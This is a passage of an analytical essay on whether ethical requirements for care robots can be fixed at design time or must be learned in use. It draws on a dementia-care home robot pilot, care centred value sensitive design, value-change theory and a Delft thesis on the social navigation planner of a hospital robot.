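# Whether ethical requirements for care robots can be specified in advance or must be learned in use

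## Care robots and the question of when their ethics is settled

A care robot does or supports part of the work of caring for a person at home, in a care home or in a hospital. In *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025) divide these robots into physically assistive ones, which lift people or fetch things, and socially assistive ones, which give reminders, talk or keep people company, though the two groups overlap considerably. The people these robots serve are often frail, and many have dementia. On one view, designers can and should specify how a robot treats them before it is put into use. On the opposing view, carer and patient work out together what good care is as they go, so the robot has to adapt or learn after it arrives.

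*The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a care robot in an apartment in Durham, New Hampshire. Brian Marquis, 59, has dementia and a traumatic brain injury from a 2012 car crash. His wife Brenda, who uses a motorized wheelchair, looks after him. Their robot, which they call Robbie, is a Stretch 4, a wheeled machine that the Californian company Hello Robot sells for nearly $30,000. A University of New Hampshire laboratory runs it as a pilot. Several times a day it rolls into the living room. It asks Brian whether he wants to exercise and plays a workout video if he says yes. It also reminds him to eat lunch and drink water. The care protocol it follows hangs on the couple's wall and covers exercise, meals, medicine, the evening routine, and washing prompts that start only after Brian has gone into the bathroom. Brenda, who used to be afraid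 of leaving him for long, now goes out for groceries or a game of mahjong.

Suppose Brenda is at the mahjong game when Robbie, the care robot, reminds Brian to take his medicine, and he says no. Robbie reminds him again. Brian says no again and tells the robot to leave Brenda alone. Should it call her?

Engineers can write down an answer to this. *UNH Awarded $2.8 Million to Develop Robots to Care for People*, a University of New Hampshire grant announcement, describes a plan in which a sensor beside the pill bottle registers that nobody has moved it, the robot reminds the patient aloud, and the robot alerts a remote caregiver if a few attempts fail. Carers' views vary more. In *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) interviewed 14 dementia caregivers and practitioners about what a robot should do when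 a person becomes confused about the time or place. Ten wanted it to bring in a caregiver in some situations, such as those with a safety risk. One family carer preferred a phone call, since the matter might be urgent. A mental health practitioner thought it would be much better if the robot could get the person back to bed without disturbing the carer. However, the study included nobody in Brian's position, and it is his refusal that is at stake.

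### The working vocabulary

An ethical requirement states how a robot must or must not treat people, precisely enough that someone can judge the robot's behaviour against it. "Respect Brian's dignity" is too vague to qualify, but "Do not prompt Brian to wash unless he has entered the bathroom" is precise enough, and Robbie's protocol already contains something close to it.

Run-time is the period when the robot is operating, as opposed to when people are designing it. Brian answers the exercise question at run-time, but somebody decided at design time how to word the question and to allow only yes or no as an answer.

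Verification means showing that a system meets its stated requirements. To verify the washing rule, a tester could walk through every room of a mock apartment and check that the prompt comes in the bathroom and nowhere else. Validation means showing that the stated requirements are the right ones, which this test cannot do. Brian might hate the prompt when a guest is within earshot, and then a robot that follows the rule perfectly would be following a bad rule. Sanborn (2025), in *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing*, reports a similar case from the university's home pilots, in which a participant was at first interested in a daily reminder to put on the right shoes for a walk but later found it too intrusive because he already knew he could do it.

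Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system before and during its use. When Brenda leaves for the afternoon, she relies on Robbie. Assurance for that reliance would include laboratory results, a log of reminders given and missed in the apartment, and an argument for why this evidence applies while she is away. In another home, Arthanat, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Co-Design of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Innovations for Healthy Aging*, set up a robot to detect when a person at high risk of falling tried to get out of bed, warn them not to stand, and alert the caregiver. After rigorous laboratory testing, the robot gave two correct alarms in the home. This is encouraging but thin evidence, and a full assurance argument would also need the number of false alarms and of attempts to get up that the robot missed.

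Certification is a formal finding, by the maker or an outside body, that a product meets a standard or law. A certificate for Robbie would cover the machine and its software, and Brenda's satisfaction with the robot would not substitute for one. The New Hampshire project had not reached that stage in November 2025, when its technical lead, the computer scientist Momotaz Begum, told Sanborn that the system was still "a research prototype maintained by graduate students".

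### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid design

The usual names for the ways of building ethical behaviour into a machine come from machine ethics, the field concerned with enabling computers and robots to make ethical decisions. In top-down design, the designers state principles and derive the robot's behaviour from them. For the medicine case, they might write that the robot must protect the patient's health and respect refusals, but that health takes priority when missing a dose is dangerous. The program then works out from these principles whether to call Brenda.

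In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) write that an engineer would naturally treat ethics as another set of constraints on the program, including hard constraints that always hold and soft ones that may give way to other goals. The resulting robot has what they call "bounded morality", which means it behaves inoffensively as long as each situation fits the constraints its designers predicted. They also point out that engineers are good at building systems for well-specified tasks, but moral behaviour has no clear task specification.

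Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021) argue in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability* that general principles are too vague to guide a robot through a complicated situation, and that a robot that applies them literally may go badly wrong. A robot told to protect people might stop them from doing anything, since the less they do, the less likely they are to get hurt. Adding rules makes conflicts between them more likely, and adding criteria for when one rule overrides another tends to produce new dilemmas.

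In bottom-up design, the robot learns its behaviour from cases or feedback. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes a large example from outside robotics, Delphi, a language model that learned to predict moral judgements from 1.7 million human annotations. Robbie could similarly learn from a large file of refusals, each with a carer's verdict on what the robot should have done, or adjust its behaviour whenever Brenda or Brian approves or complains. The designers would then not have to write the rules. However, according to *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025), this approach is exposed to any bias in the training data and is less transparent than explicit principles. Pirni and colleagues also concede that bottom-up learning can be slow and full of mistakes, which in a home would affect the people living there.

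Hybrids combine stated principles with learning. Pirni and colleagues propose one that gives the robot two orienting principles, autonomy and vulnerability, with neither ranked above the other, and lets it correct its behaviour according to how people react. Their framework is conceptual, and they have not built the robot. The system that Arthanat and colleagues took into homes is a more ordinary mixture of explicit rules and learned models. A planner compares the state of the home with guidelines that the users have specified and decides whether to start a care service, and a decision tree lays out the steps. Computer vision recognises activities such as eating or taking medicine, and a large language model handles conversation, with a written prompt and guardrails to keep it to the role of a concise helper.

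### What a robot might learn, and when

Because a single robot can mix the approaches in this way, it matters which part of its behaviour is learned. At least four parts could be learned.

A robot might learn the norms, for instance that a person's refusal should carry weight. Alternatively, designers might supply the norms and the robot might learn their order of priority for one person. Brian, say, minds being watched more than he minds a late pill. Designers might also supply both the norms and the priorities, so that the robot learns only to recognise situations. *Exploring home robot capabilities by medium fidelity prototyping* (2017) is a clear example. Eleven simple sensors covered a small mock apartment, and a trained classifier picked out anomalous patterns in their data, such as a fall might cause. Designers had written the response in advance. The robot drove to the spot to investigate,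 and a timeout alone was enough for it to announce that a call for help had gone out. Finally, a robot might learn its whole behaviour, going from situation to action with no separate list of norms.

Real systems also fall between these. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance* (2025) combines reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, with four types of verbal help for a person with dementia doing a daily task. They range from no assistance through encouragement and leading questions to explicit instruction. The designers defined all four in advance, so learning can affect which type a person gets and when, but cannot add a fifth, such as scolding.

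These differences affect how the robot can be tested. If Robbie has learned only to recognise situations, its typical error is to call Brenda because Brian has dozed off in his chair, and a tester can use labelled recordings to measure how often that happens. If Robbie has learned the norms, it might wrongly treat refusals as noise. A tester can catch that error only by already knowing the right norms, and a designer who knew them could have specified them in advance.

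When a robot should learn is a separate question. It can learn before deployment, after which the designers freeze it, so the user receives the same robot that was tested. It can also learn during set-up with the user and then stop. One practitioner whom Akinrintoyo and Salomons interviewed said that a robot should know whether a person likes being told or being asked. A few days of set-up could establish that. Or the robot can learn continuously, so that it behaves differently in September than it did in June. Dementia is a reason to want continuous learning, because what the robot learns during set-up goes out of date. A family carer in the same interviews recalled that reminding a relative what time of day it was worked well early on but later made no difference.

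Requirements can be learned in use by researchers rather than by the robot. In the New Hampshire home trials, five couples lived with a robot for between one and six months, and Arthanat and colleagues found that protocols tied to the clock did not suit days that varied so much. They rewrote the program to replace fixed times with triggers that depended on context, so that the morning routine began when the person woke up. The rules did not change between rewrites, and anyone could have inspected them.

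### Two claims behind the dispute

People who think a care robot's ethics can be settled only once it is in use may be making either of two claims, which have quite different consequences for testing.

Pirni and colleagues argue that nobody can imagine every scenario, so any list of rules will leave a care robot facing situations its designers did not foresee. Akinrintoyo and Salomons's interviews with carers support this. Several carers said that they often leave a confused person uncorrected, because correction at the wrong moment causes anger or distress, and one said that staff sometimes tell the truth and sometimes don't. Designers would find it hard to predict this without seeing care in practice. Leineweber and colleagues reviewed 248 publications and found at least 60 broad ethical aspects of social robots in elderly care. They report that on most dimensions the same technology can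 do good or harm depending on the circumstances. For example, a robot may make someone less dependent on other people but more dependent on a device that breaks down.

Under the foresight claim, there is a right thing for Robbie to do when Brian refuses his medicine. The designers don't know what it is, but they can learn more. Begum told Sanborn that as more families took part, she hoped to cover enough variation to build a database of care services that would meet most needs. She added that the team had not yet done this, and that every new participant brought new technical challenges.

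If the foresight claim is true, designers testing a care robot before deployment will not know the right behavior for every situation. They can fill some of these gaps by trying the robot in more homes. They can also restrict it to situations they have covered and have it hand the rest to a human. After deployment, they would keep collecting evidence and turn each surprise into a test case for the next version. They could still verify as usual that the robot meets its requirements, but they would never quite finish validating that those requirements are the right ones.

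The relationship claim is that, for some choices, no right answer exists before the care relationship does. Whether Robbie should call Brenda over Brian's objection might be such a choice, though whether it may hit him obviously is not. Writers in care ethics hold that good care takes shape in practice, between particular people. Pirni and colleagues come close to the relationship claim when they deny that anyone outside a situation can make appropriate decisions on behalf of those involved. On their account, such decisions become more accurate as those involved build a shared history.

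A designer could reply that people have different preferences, so the robot should ask. Allen and colleagues raised the possibility of an owner-specified setting for whether a robot should rush to a stranger's aid when that delays its owner's tasks. Similarly, designers can fix the rule "Call Brenda if Brian agreed to that during set-up" for every household, with only his answer left to record. If use contributes only such answers, the relationship claim adds little. It adds something only if asking sometimes fails to supply the answer, because how much Brian's refusal should weigh against Brenda's worry becomes definite only as the two of them live with the robot and respond to what it does. That is a strong thesis and needs its own argument, since stories of changed preferences fit both claims. Perhaps the man with the shoe reminder was always going to find it demeaning and a better interview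 would have revealed that, or perhaps there was nothing to reveal until he had lived with a machine that told him about his shoes every day.

If the relationship claim is true, the choices it covers have no correct answers before deployment. A laboratory could not mark the call to Brenda as correct or incorrect, but it could still test how the robot makes the choice: whether it asks before it acts, whether it carries a change of mind over to the next day, and whether it stays inside limits that do not depend on the relationship. A robot that passed would be fit to enter the home, but the test would not settle what it should do there about the pills. Verdicts from ethicists or other families would be weak training data for these choices because they come from outside the relationship. Allen, Smit and Wallach had already noted in *Artificial Morality* (2005) that different strategies for building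 moral machines need different criteria for success.

### Four questions for any design

Few designs are purely one thing or the other, so it helps to put the same four questions to each:

- What do the designers fix beforehand?
- What do they leave to use?
- Who decides?
- What can a tester check before deployment?

The protocol on the wall specifies Robbie's prompts and the events that trigger them in advance, while Brian's yes or no to exercise is left to use. In the university's home trials, caregivers set the goals in consultation with the people they cared for, and the research team programmed the protocols. If a rule about refused medicine were made the same way, Brenda would have more say than Brian in whether Robbie calls her when he has asked it not to. A laboratory test can establish that Robbie makes the call after the set number of refusals. Whether it should make the call is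 a matter for validation, and how much validation is possible before the robot is installed in the home depends on which of the two claims is true.

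## Care centred value sensitive design, applied to lifting and urine testing

Value sensitive design (VSD) lets designers do part of that validation early. They find out what matters to the people a technology will affect, and take it into account while they can still change the machine. According to *About VSD*, a page on the method's website, the approach dates from the 1990s and covers both direct stakeholders, who use a system, and indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without using it.

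*Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI* (Umbrello, Capasso and colleagues, 2021) describes three investigations that designers repeat and combine. In the conceptual investigation, they list the stakeholders, define the values at stake and look for possible trade-offs. In the empirical investigation, they study the stakeholders' circumstances and how they understand the values. In the technical investigation, they examine which features of a design support a value and which hinder it. For Robbie, the robot in the New Hampshire apartment, designers doing the conceptual work would identify Brian's privacy, Brenda's peace of mind and perhaps the privacy of a visitor who never agreed to a camera. Interviews might then show that Brian minds the camera only near the bathroom, and an engineer could check whether a door sensor would be enough for the washing prompt.

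People who practise value sensitive design (VSD) reject the idea that a machine is a neutral tool whose effects depend wholly on its user. However, VSD does not commit them to any ethical theory, so it leaves open which values a care robot's design should reflect. Care centred value sensitive design (CCVSD) is an attempt to fill that gap.

### The care centred framework

The ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe (2012), in *Designing robots with care*, asked how designers could make care robots that support the fundamental values in care. She thought neither side could win the argument about care robots in general, because although a care practice looks better with a human in it than with a robot, real carers often fall short of the ideal, and some abuse their patients. She wanted a way to evaluate particular robots and guide the design of new ones.

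As van Wynsberghe (2016) explains in *Service robots, care ethics, and design*, she took her values from care ethics. Care ethicists start from relationships, roles and responsibilities, and they do not offer an equation that solves a moral problem. One of them, Joan Tronto, divided care into four stages, each with its own value:

- Caring about: someone notices a need. The value is attentiveness.
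- Caring for: someone takes on the job of meeting it. The value is responsibility.
- Care giving: someone does the physical work. The value is competence.
- Care receiving: carer and patient find out how well the care met the need. The value is reciprocity, which means that the patient responds and so helps to guide the care.

An evaluator using CCVSD describes the context, the care practice, the actors, the type of robot, and how the four values appear in people's actions. The context might be a hospital ward, a nursing home or a private home. The robot might replace the carer or only help her.

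A care practice is more than a task. In the lecture *Understanding the complexity of care in context*, van Wynsberghe gives bathing as an example. The nurse draws a curtain, chats with the patient, and gets the water temperature and the force of her hands right. The curtain gives the patient privacy, and the chat builds trust that matters later, when a nurse needs honest answers about symptoms or wants the patient to take a medicine. A designer who saw bathing only as removing dirt would miss most of this.

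Van Wynsberghe also sets two conditions for a care practice: it must respond to a need, and the one in need must take part intentionally. Under these conditions, a milking robot is part of a care practice because the cow needs relief and walks up to the robot to get it, but a bartending robot is not, because beer is not a need.

Designers can use the framework retrospectively or prospectively. In a retrospective evaluation, they already have a prototype. They describe the current practice, then the robot's capabilities, then the practice with the robot in it, and compare the practice with and without the robot. If development is far along, they may be able to make only small changes to hardware or software. In prospective use, they start with a practice in which people need help and choose the robot's capabilities to suit it, so they can still change the whole interface or the robot's degree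 of autonomy. The aim is a robot that preserves, and preferably improves, the reciprocity between carer and patient.

### Lifting a patient

In her lecture, van Wynsberghe examines lifting in a nursing home, starting with the equipment already in use. A nurse uses a remote-controlled mechanical lift to raise the patient out of bed and lower him into a chair. Nobody touches him, and because he hangs quite high and the nurse is watching the remote, they can't make eye contact.

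The four values are met unevenly even before a robot is introduced. It is unclear whether the nurse is attending to the patient or to the remote. She shares responsibility with the lift, which the patient trusts because he trusts her and the institution. The lift is competent in angle, speed and duration but has no social skill. Reciprocity remains because the nurse is there to judge whether and when the lift has worked, which the machine cannot perceive.

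If the nursing home replaces the lift with RI-MAN, a robot from the Riken institute in Japan that lifts patients autonomously, it relies on the robot to fulfil all four values. The patient gets no human touch, eye contact or conversation, and any trust he develops is in the machine. Van Wynsberghe asks whether he will still trust the human carer later.

HAL (Hybrid Assistive Limb), an exoskeleton made by Cyberdyne, gives a different result. It takes some of the weight while a person does the lifting. Attentiveness and reciprocity stay between carer and patient, but the carer shares competence and responsibility with the machine, since she has to master the suit and it handles part of the lift.

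She concludes that HAL is ethically sound for hospitals and nursing homes, where carers and patients need to establish trust. She allows that RI-MAN could be acceptable in the home. One reason, according to Umbrello and colleagues, is that carer and patient may already trust each other there, so privacy and safety can take priority.

The comparison is useful partly because it sets RI-MAN against the lift that nursing homes already have, rather than against a nurse lifting by hand, which would make any machine look cold. Much of the human contact had been lost before RI-MAN was introduced. The recommendation depends on the empirical claim that contact during lifting builds trust, and that this trust makes patients more honest and more willing to follow their care plan. This is plausible, but the lecture offers no measurements. Researchers could test it by comparing wards. If patients lifted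 by a robot are just as frank with their nurses, much of the case against RI-MAN fails, though van Wynsberghe could still say that the relationship is worth having for its own sake. Engineers can also make touch a design goal. Kurata, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental investigation of a powered lifting assistance device introducing direct touch*, tested a powered lift that brings carer and patient into direct contact.

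*When Should We Use Care Robots?* (Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, 2015) uses a distinction from the philosophy of action to explain why some patients do not want the contact. People do a goal-directed activity mainly for a result outside it, such as driving to work in order to get there. In a practice-oriented activity, the main point is the activity itself. Spending an evening with friends is an example, since an efficient exchange of news would not be a substitute. Most activities are a bit of both, and what someone is doing also depends on how one describes it. Lifting can be described as transport from bed to wheelchair, but also as a moment when the carer can assess the patient's condition and the two of them form a relationship.

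Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe hold that both descriptions of lifting are legitimate. An old person who thinks of it as transport may reasonably prefer a machine that enables her to get up, rather than a compassionate human who helps her. Another person may refuse the robot even if it is safer. Since this disagreement may be impossible to resolve, Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe would rather leave the choice to patients.

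They argue that a nursing home cannot comply with every preference, because it has rules and many residents, and that a lifting robot should not drop a competent adult over a balcony even if he asks it to. They also worry that once an institution has bought the robots, it will feel financial pressure to use them on everyone, while patients who want a human need it to keep employing human carers.

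### The urine-testing robot

When a nurse lifts a patient, the transport and the human encounter happen in the same movement, so a designer cannot easily give only the transport to a robot. Urine collection seems easier to divide. Nurses on children's cancer wards collect samples to test for toxins from chemotherapy, which can pass through skin, and they often lack the time to put on protective clothing. The visit to the child matters for care, but the minute at the toilet does not seem to. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe conclude that a robot may take over that part, as long as the nurse stays connected to the rest.

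Van Wynsberghe's design for this is the "wee-bot", which is hypothetical. It would work as follows:

1. The robot drives itself to the patient's room.
2. It waits until a nurse signals that she is there.
3. It enters the bathroom alone and takes the sample from the toilet or a waste bin. It never attaches anything to the child.
4. It comes out, confirms again that the nurse is present, and tells her that it has the sample.
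5. She either sends it to the laboratory or has it do the analysis and send the results to the oncologist.

Van Wynsberghe includes the stops at steps 2 and 4 so that a human knows the collection has happened and is responsible for getting the results to the oncologist. The robot could collect, analyse and report without involving anyone, so an engineer who cared only about efficiency would delete these steps.

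The stops turn a value into an ethical requirement that someone can test. A tester can put the robot in a mock ward with no nurse and see whether it stays out of the bathroom. But the test covers only part of the value. A nurse can press the button while thinking about the patient next door, and the robot will confirm her presence even though nobody was attentive. The stops also take up the time of nurses who are already too busy to dress properly for the job. If waiting for the robot takes longer than collecting the sample by hand, they will look for a way round it, and only a trial on a real ward could show whether they do.

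### From a value to a requirement

The wee-bot example shows little of how designers turn values into a machine. Umbrello and colleagues describe that process for PHAROS 2.0, a robot that shows older people exercises at home, recognises by camera which exercise they are doing and reports to medical staff. They think CCVSD is too narrow for a robot like this, because machine learning systems involve companies and health services as well as the carer and the patient. So they add values from the United Nations' development goals for designers to promote, and values from a European expert group on AI for designers to respect as constraints. They also include values that arise in the particular setting, such as emotional attachment.

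To get from values to engineering they use a "values hierarchy", a tool from the Delft philosopher Ibo van de Poel. Values are at the top, norms (what to do or avoid) in the middle, and design requirements at the bottom. Each level exists for the sake of the one above it. One chain in *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI* runs like this:

- Value: respect for human autonomy.
- Norm: "receiver-contextualised intervention", which means roughly that the system should fit what it does to the person it is doing it to.
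- Requirement: the robot automatically recognises whether it is dealing with a patient or a member of the medical staff.

The recognition requirement is easy to test by having patients and nurses approach the robot a few hundred times and counting its mistakes. It is harder to show that meeting the requirement supports autonomy, because a robot could recognise the patient perfectly and then take orders only from the nurse. Umbrello and colleagues also list prompts that let the person override or modify what the robot does, which are much more directly connected to autonomy. Recognition may also need personal data, so a requirement that serves autonomy can reduce privacy. They point out that PHAROS 2.0 already stores information about users' health, exercise and carers.

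They do not present the chain as a proof. Other designers could translate the same value differently, and the context of use would change the result. The hierarchy records the reasons for the design. If the recognition feature annoys everybody, the team can look up what it was for and find another way to serve autonomy.

### Which values, and whose

Umbrello and colleagues summarise a dilemma that critics raise about where VSD gets its values. If designers start with a ready-made list, the items are too vague to decide anything about a particular machine. If they ask stakeholders instead, they collect preferences, with no principled way to tell which of these carry moral weight or which should take priority.

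Batya Friedman, who pioneered VSD, has since grounded its values in human well-being, justice and dignity. Van Wynsberghe grounds VSD in care ethics, though she concedes that a designer could in principle use another theory, such as one based on duties or consequences. CCVSD makes the moral starting point explicit, which is an improvement, but she gives someone who rejects care ethics no reason to accept her four values.

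Van Wynsberghe's lecture treats the values in hospital guidelines and mission statements as covered by Tronto's four values or analogous to them. Umbrello and colleagues disagree, arguing that this overlooks privacy and efficiency. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) gives them some support. It reports interviews and focus groups with care receivers, caregivers, therapists and relatives, and identifies calmness and collaboration as important values that researchers had neglected. Calmness could be placed under attentiveness, but a designer working only from Tronto's four values might never have thought of it. Van Wynsberghe's own work with Santoni de Sio allows for individual autonomy, so the list is less closed in practice than it looks.

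Despite its focus on relationships, CCVSD does not easily settle whose values count. An ethicist and a roboticist carry out the analysis, so the patient's part reaches the design through their description of it. Van Wynsberghe also requires the patient to take part intentionally, which excludes an infant or a person in a coma. She says that they still deserve care but cannot take part in a reciprocal interaction at that moment. A baby who stops crying when fed does not meet her standard, and a person with late dementia who turns away from a spoon may not either. People with late dementia are among the most likely users of care robots. The framework would be more useful if it treated such reactions as weak guidance.

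Carers have interests too. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* proposes enriching CCVSD to deal with exploitation, which an evaluator could overlook if she asked only how well the patient fared.

### When values conflict

In an abstract published by Delft Design for Values, van de Poel defines a value conflict in design as a case where the best option according to one value is not the best according to another. Critics of value sensitive design say it has no good way to resolve such conflicts.

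CCVSD and its extensions have three resources here. Designers can let the context set priorities, as when trust comes first in a nursing home and privacy at home. They can divide the activity so that the conflict shrinks, which is how the wee-bot protects the nurse without removing her. Where they cannot divide it, as in lifting, they can leave the choice to the patient. (A more radical charge, that designers make many trade-offs that belong to patients, lies behind the later Attento proposal.)

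These will not cover every case. Suppose a nursing home can afford exoskeletons or autonomous lifts but not both, and its residents disagree about which they want. Van Wynsberghe says that the decision-makers must then weigh consequences and duties, starting from the relationships involved. That describes moral judgement fairly, and critics are right that it isn't a procedure. Care ethicists would answer that nobody else has a trustworthy procedure either, and I don't think the critics who want one have produced one.

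### When values change after release

A team could choose the right values, resolve every conflict and still find a few years later that its robot no longer fits. Van de Poel's *Design for value change* (2018) points out that writers on VSD had paid little attention to how values change while people adopt and use a technology. Van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, a paper van de Poel co-wrote, distinguish five kinds of change:

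- A new value emerges, as sustainability did in the twentieth century.
- An existing value becomes relevant to a technology, as health did for wind turbines after studies of their noise.
- Priorities shift, as when car designers began to give more weight to pedestrians.
- People understand a value differently. Privacy used to mean a room of one's own and now often means control of data.
- Designers have to specify a value differently, as when the European Union outlawed battery cages for hens.

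Their closest example to a care robot is Google Glass. People found the camera glasses intrusive even when they were not recording, and so discovered that privacy at a dinner table involves more than data. A family might feel the same about a robot parked in the corner with its camera off, even if its designer had thought of privacy as data protection and met every requirement on her list.

Van der Weij and colleagues recommend that designers use scenarios to anticipate changes, and keep monitoring and redesigning throughout a product's life. They also want designs that cope better with surprises. An adaptable robot has settings or parts that people can alter. A robot that is flexible in use can do its job in several ways without alteration, like a thermostat that also works by hand. A value-robust robot remains good enough under different sets of values, and designers find one by picking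 the option with the best average score across those sets. I would be wary of using the average in care, because an option with a good average can still be miserable for a patient with unusual values.

The reply that VSD is iterative answers the charge that designers settle values once and for all. Van Wynsberghe presents her six steps in sequence but says that a team may finish them all and then repeat the third to the sixth with a new prototype. Umbrello and colleagues include limited field use in prototyping, and they note that designers can still recall care robots because so few are in service. Recall will become harder as sales grow. Somebody also has to pay for the monitoring, and the robot keeps acting on the old values until the next version is ready.

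Redesign is also far too slow for some of the changes that matter in care. Van Wynsberghe holds that needs differ between people and can change from one minute to the next, and she quotes Tronto's warning that institutions which presume fixed needs are "likely to be mistaken and to inflict harm". A nurse can respond to such changes much faster than a design team can revise a robot, which is a good reason for the stops in the wee-bot's routine.

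### How much the method fixes in advance

In CCVSD, van Wynsberghe takes the names of the four values from a theory before anyone visits a ward. But she and Santoni de Sio say that what each value amounts to is specific to the practice, the context and the individual patient. The evaluator therefore doesn't deduce a robot's behaviour from the theory, as is commonly supposed, but first describes how people lift, bathe or collect samples now, and then asks how a robot would change the practice.

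The designers specify mainly the robot's role. The wee-bot collects urine from the toilet, attaches nothing to the child and waits for a nurse. The nurse decides what happens to the sample, and how she talks to the child meanwhile is up to the two of them. In lifting, patients should have a say in whether they encounter a robot at all. Before deployment, a tester can check that the wee-bot collects and waits as specified. People can find out only on the ward whether care there stays attentive with the robot in use, and the evidence so far is limited. *From care practices to speculative vignettes* reported no known empirical study that had followed the CCVSD method. *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, a Delft thesis, found that identical robot behaviour drew different value judgements in different care settings.

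So van Wynsberghe can accept much of the relationship claim, that some choices have no right answer until carer and patient work one out. Her designs leave such choices to them and keep the robot from interfering. This works when there is a nurse outside the bathroom door, but less well for Robbie, whose main attraction is that Brenda can leave the apartment. If Brian refuses his pills while she is out, no carer is there to make the decision.

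Van Wynsberghe writes that a robot with enough artificial intelligence to notice changing needs and respond to them might become a reciprocal partner, and she mentions a game-playing home robot that could learn its user's behaviour. CCVSD therefore allows a robot's behaviour to change in use. But she left the evaluation of such robots to future work, and her method includes no test for whether what a robot learns from Brian is good for him.

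## Trials of the design method with engineers, care staff and residents

Van Wynsberghe developed CCVSD largely on paper. Nicolas Landuyt is one of the few people to have built something with it. He finished his Delft student thesis, *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, in January 2026. He did the work as an intern at Heemskerk Innovative Technology, a small Dutch robotics company that has worked on nuclear technology and remote-controlled machines and is now moving into health care. Landuyt worked on the software that steers the company's TIAGo, a wheeled PAL Robotics robot with arms, along a corridor while it carries supplies or waste.

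Care matters even for a robot that touches nobody, because it constantly has to hold its course, slow down or get out of the way around people who may be frail or confused. Its movements are also easy to measure, so it is a good test of whether designers can express a value as a number.

### Engineers and nurses use the same words differently

Landuyt's interviews changed his mind about why engineers leave out care values. He had assumed they lacked the will, but the engineers wanted to help patients and had no method for working on anything they couldn't measure. The project lead said the team left this kind of validation to the last moment "purely because there is no structure now".

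This first round covered 19 people, including engineers, care workers, managers and medical staff. The engineering side is better documented. Landuyt recorded and transcribed interviews with four engineers. For the care side, he sat in on interviews run by a partner project and asked nurses and movement therapists his own questions while the robot was on site.

Nurses and engineers meant different things by the same values, which he calls the "semantic gap". On responsiveness, a nurse talked about patients who start talking back, and an engineer talked about pressing a button and hearing a click. The nurses understood attentiveness as reading a patient's body, while the engineers understood it as detection by a sensor. The nurses took responsibility to mean relief from work, and the engineers took it to mean legal liability. A team could therefore agree on all of Tronto's values while its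 members had different robots in mind.

To bridge the gap, Landuyt used van de Poel's values hierarchy to set criteria for choosing the navigation software. One chain runs like this:

- Value: responsiveness.
- Norm: "kinematic legibility", which means that people can tell from the robot's movement where it is about to go.
- Requirement: the robot's path shows its intention, for instance because it turns before it moves off.

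Meeting the requirement makes the robot less efficient. A TIAGo can slide sideways without turning, but this gives a passer-by no warning, so Landuyt made it turn first and capped its speed at 0.4 metres per second.

As with the recognition feature in PHAROS 2.0, a tester can check whether the robot meets the requirement, but not whether meeting it serves the value. The nurses meant that a patient should feel heard, and signalling its turns does not make a robot a good listener. The hierarchy gave the engineers something they could build, but it left out most of what the nurses had in mind.

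### Ethical choices hidden in the code

Landuyt's second complaint is that CCVSD has no stage for building the robot. It goes straight from describing the robot to evaluating the care practice with the robot in it. One engineer told him that it gave "limited guidance for day-to-day development behavior". Engineers usually adapt existing software, he said, and get stuck at that step. Landuyt calls the missing stage a "normative void" and argues that the software's default settings fill it.

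His best example comes from the planner, the program that chooses the robot's path from moment to moment. The standard open-source planner, Nav2, did not make the robot's intentions clear enough, so he adapted one based on "social momentum", a method from earlier robotics research. Every twentieth of a second it generates 250 possible paths, each reaching three seconds ahead, and gives each a cost:

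J = w_goal · C_goal + w_safe · C_obstacles + w_social · C_momentum

The C terms measure how poorly a path reaches the goal, avoids obstacles and shows which side the robot will pass a person on. The w terms are weights, and the planner favours paths with a low weighted total. Once the robot has begun to pass someone on the left, a path that switches to the right changes the sign of the momentum term and raises the total, so the robot keeps to one side instead of moving back and forth.

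The weights can be adjusted in principle, but in the code that Landuyt inherited they were fixed at 11 for keeping to one side and 2 for progress towards the goal. He concludes that politeness counted 5.5 times as much as efficiency in the robot's decisions, but that follows only if the two terms have similar scales. He is right, though, that a programmer had made a value trade-off by setting these numbers, and that care staff had no practical way to find or change them.

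A team can fix a robot's ethics in advance without noticing, through numbers in software it has inherited. Landuyt recommends that engineers search for these numbers before they write anything new. He also suggests giving care staff a slider between urgency and comfort that changes the weights while the robot is running. Staff on the ward would then make the decision instead of the programmer, and a tester could still try the robot at every slider position before anyone used it.

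The engineers seem to have liked Landuyt's version of the method. They stayed largely silent when he presented the ethical demands as text, but when he drew the process as a cycle, they began pointing at parts of it and arguing. This is weak evidence that the method produces better robots. Landuyt was a member of the team he was observing, and he concedes that others may struggle to repeat the result.

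### The same movement, judged in different settings

Twenty people, including care workers, managers, engineers and a doctor, evaluated the two planners by watching pairs of short videos that showed both in the same situation. In the first situation, the robot drove down a busy hallway. In the second, it met a wheelchair user and a pedestrian in a tight space. In the third, a nurse was rushing towards it in an emergency. After each pair, the interviewer asked participants which planner they would install permanently.

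With Nav2, the robot tends to hold its line and react late, often by stopping, while with social momentum it curves away early. Landuyt reports that people from hospitals saw holding the line as competent and often described curving away as erratic or inefficient. People from elderly care homes saw stopping and waiting as a lack of reciprocity, and curving away as attentiveness towards residents who cannot easily step aside. He uses the term "contextual instability" to describe how people judge identical behaviour differently in different care settings. He gives noise as another example. Hospitals want quiet robots so that patients can rest, but a roboticist told him that noise often hardly matters in elderly homes because so many residents are hard of hearing.

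This is a plausible idea, and the thesis treats it as demonstrated. However, the individual choices printed in its appendix give it much less support. The appendix lists 16 of the 20 participants. The number in each group who chose the yielding planner was:

| Participant's setting | Busy hallway | Narrow pass | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly home (7 people) | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Hospital (6 people) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
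| Clinic or disability care (3 people) | 0 | 0 | 3 |

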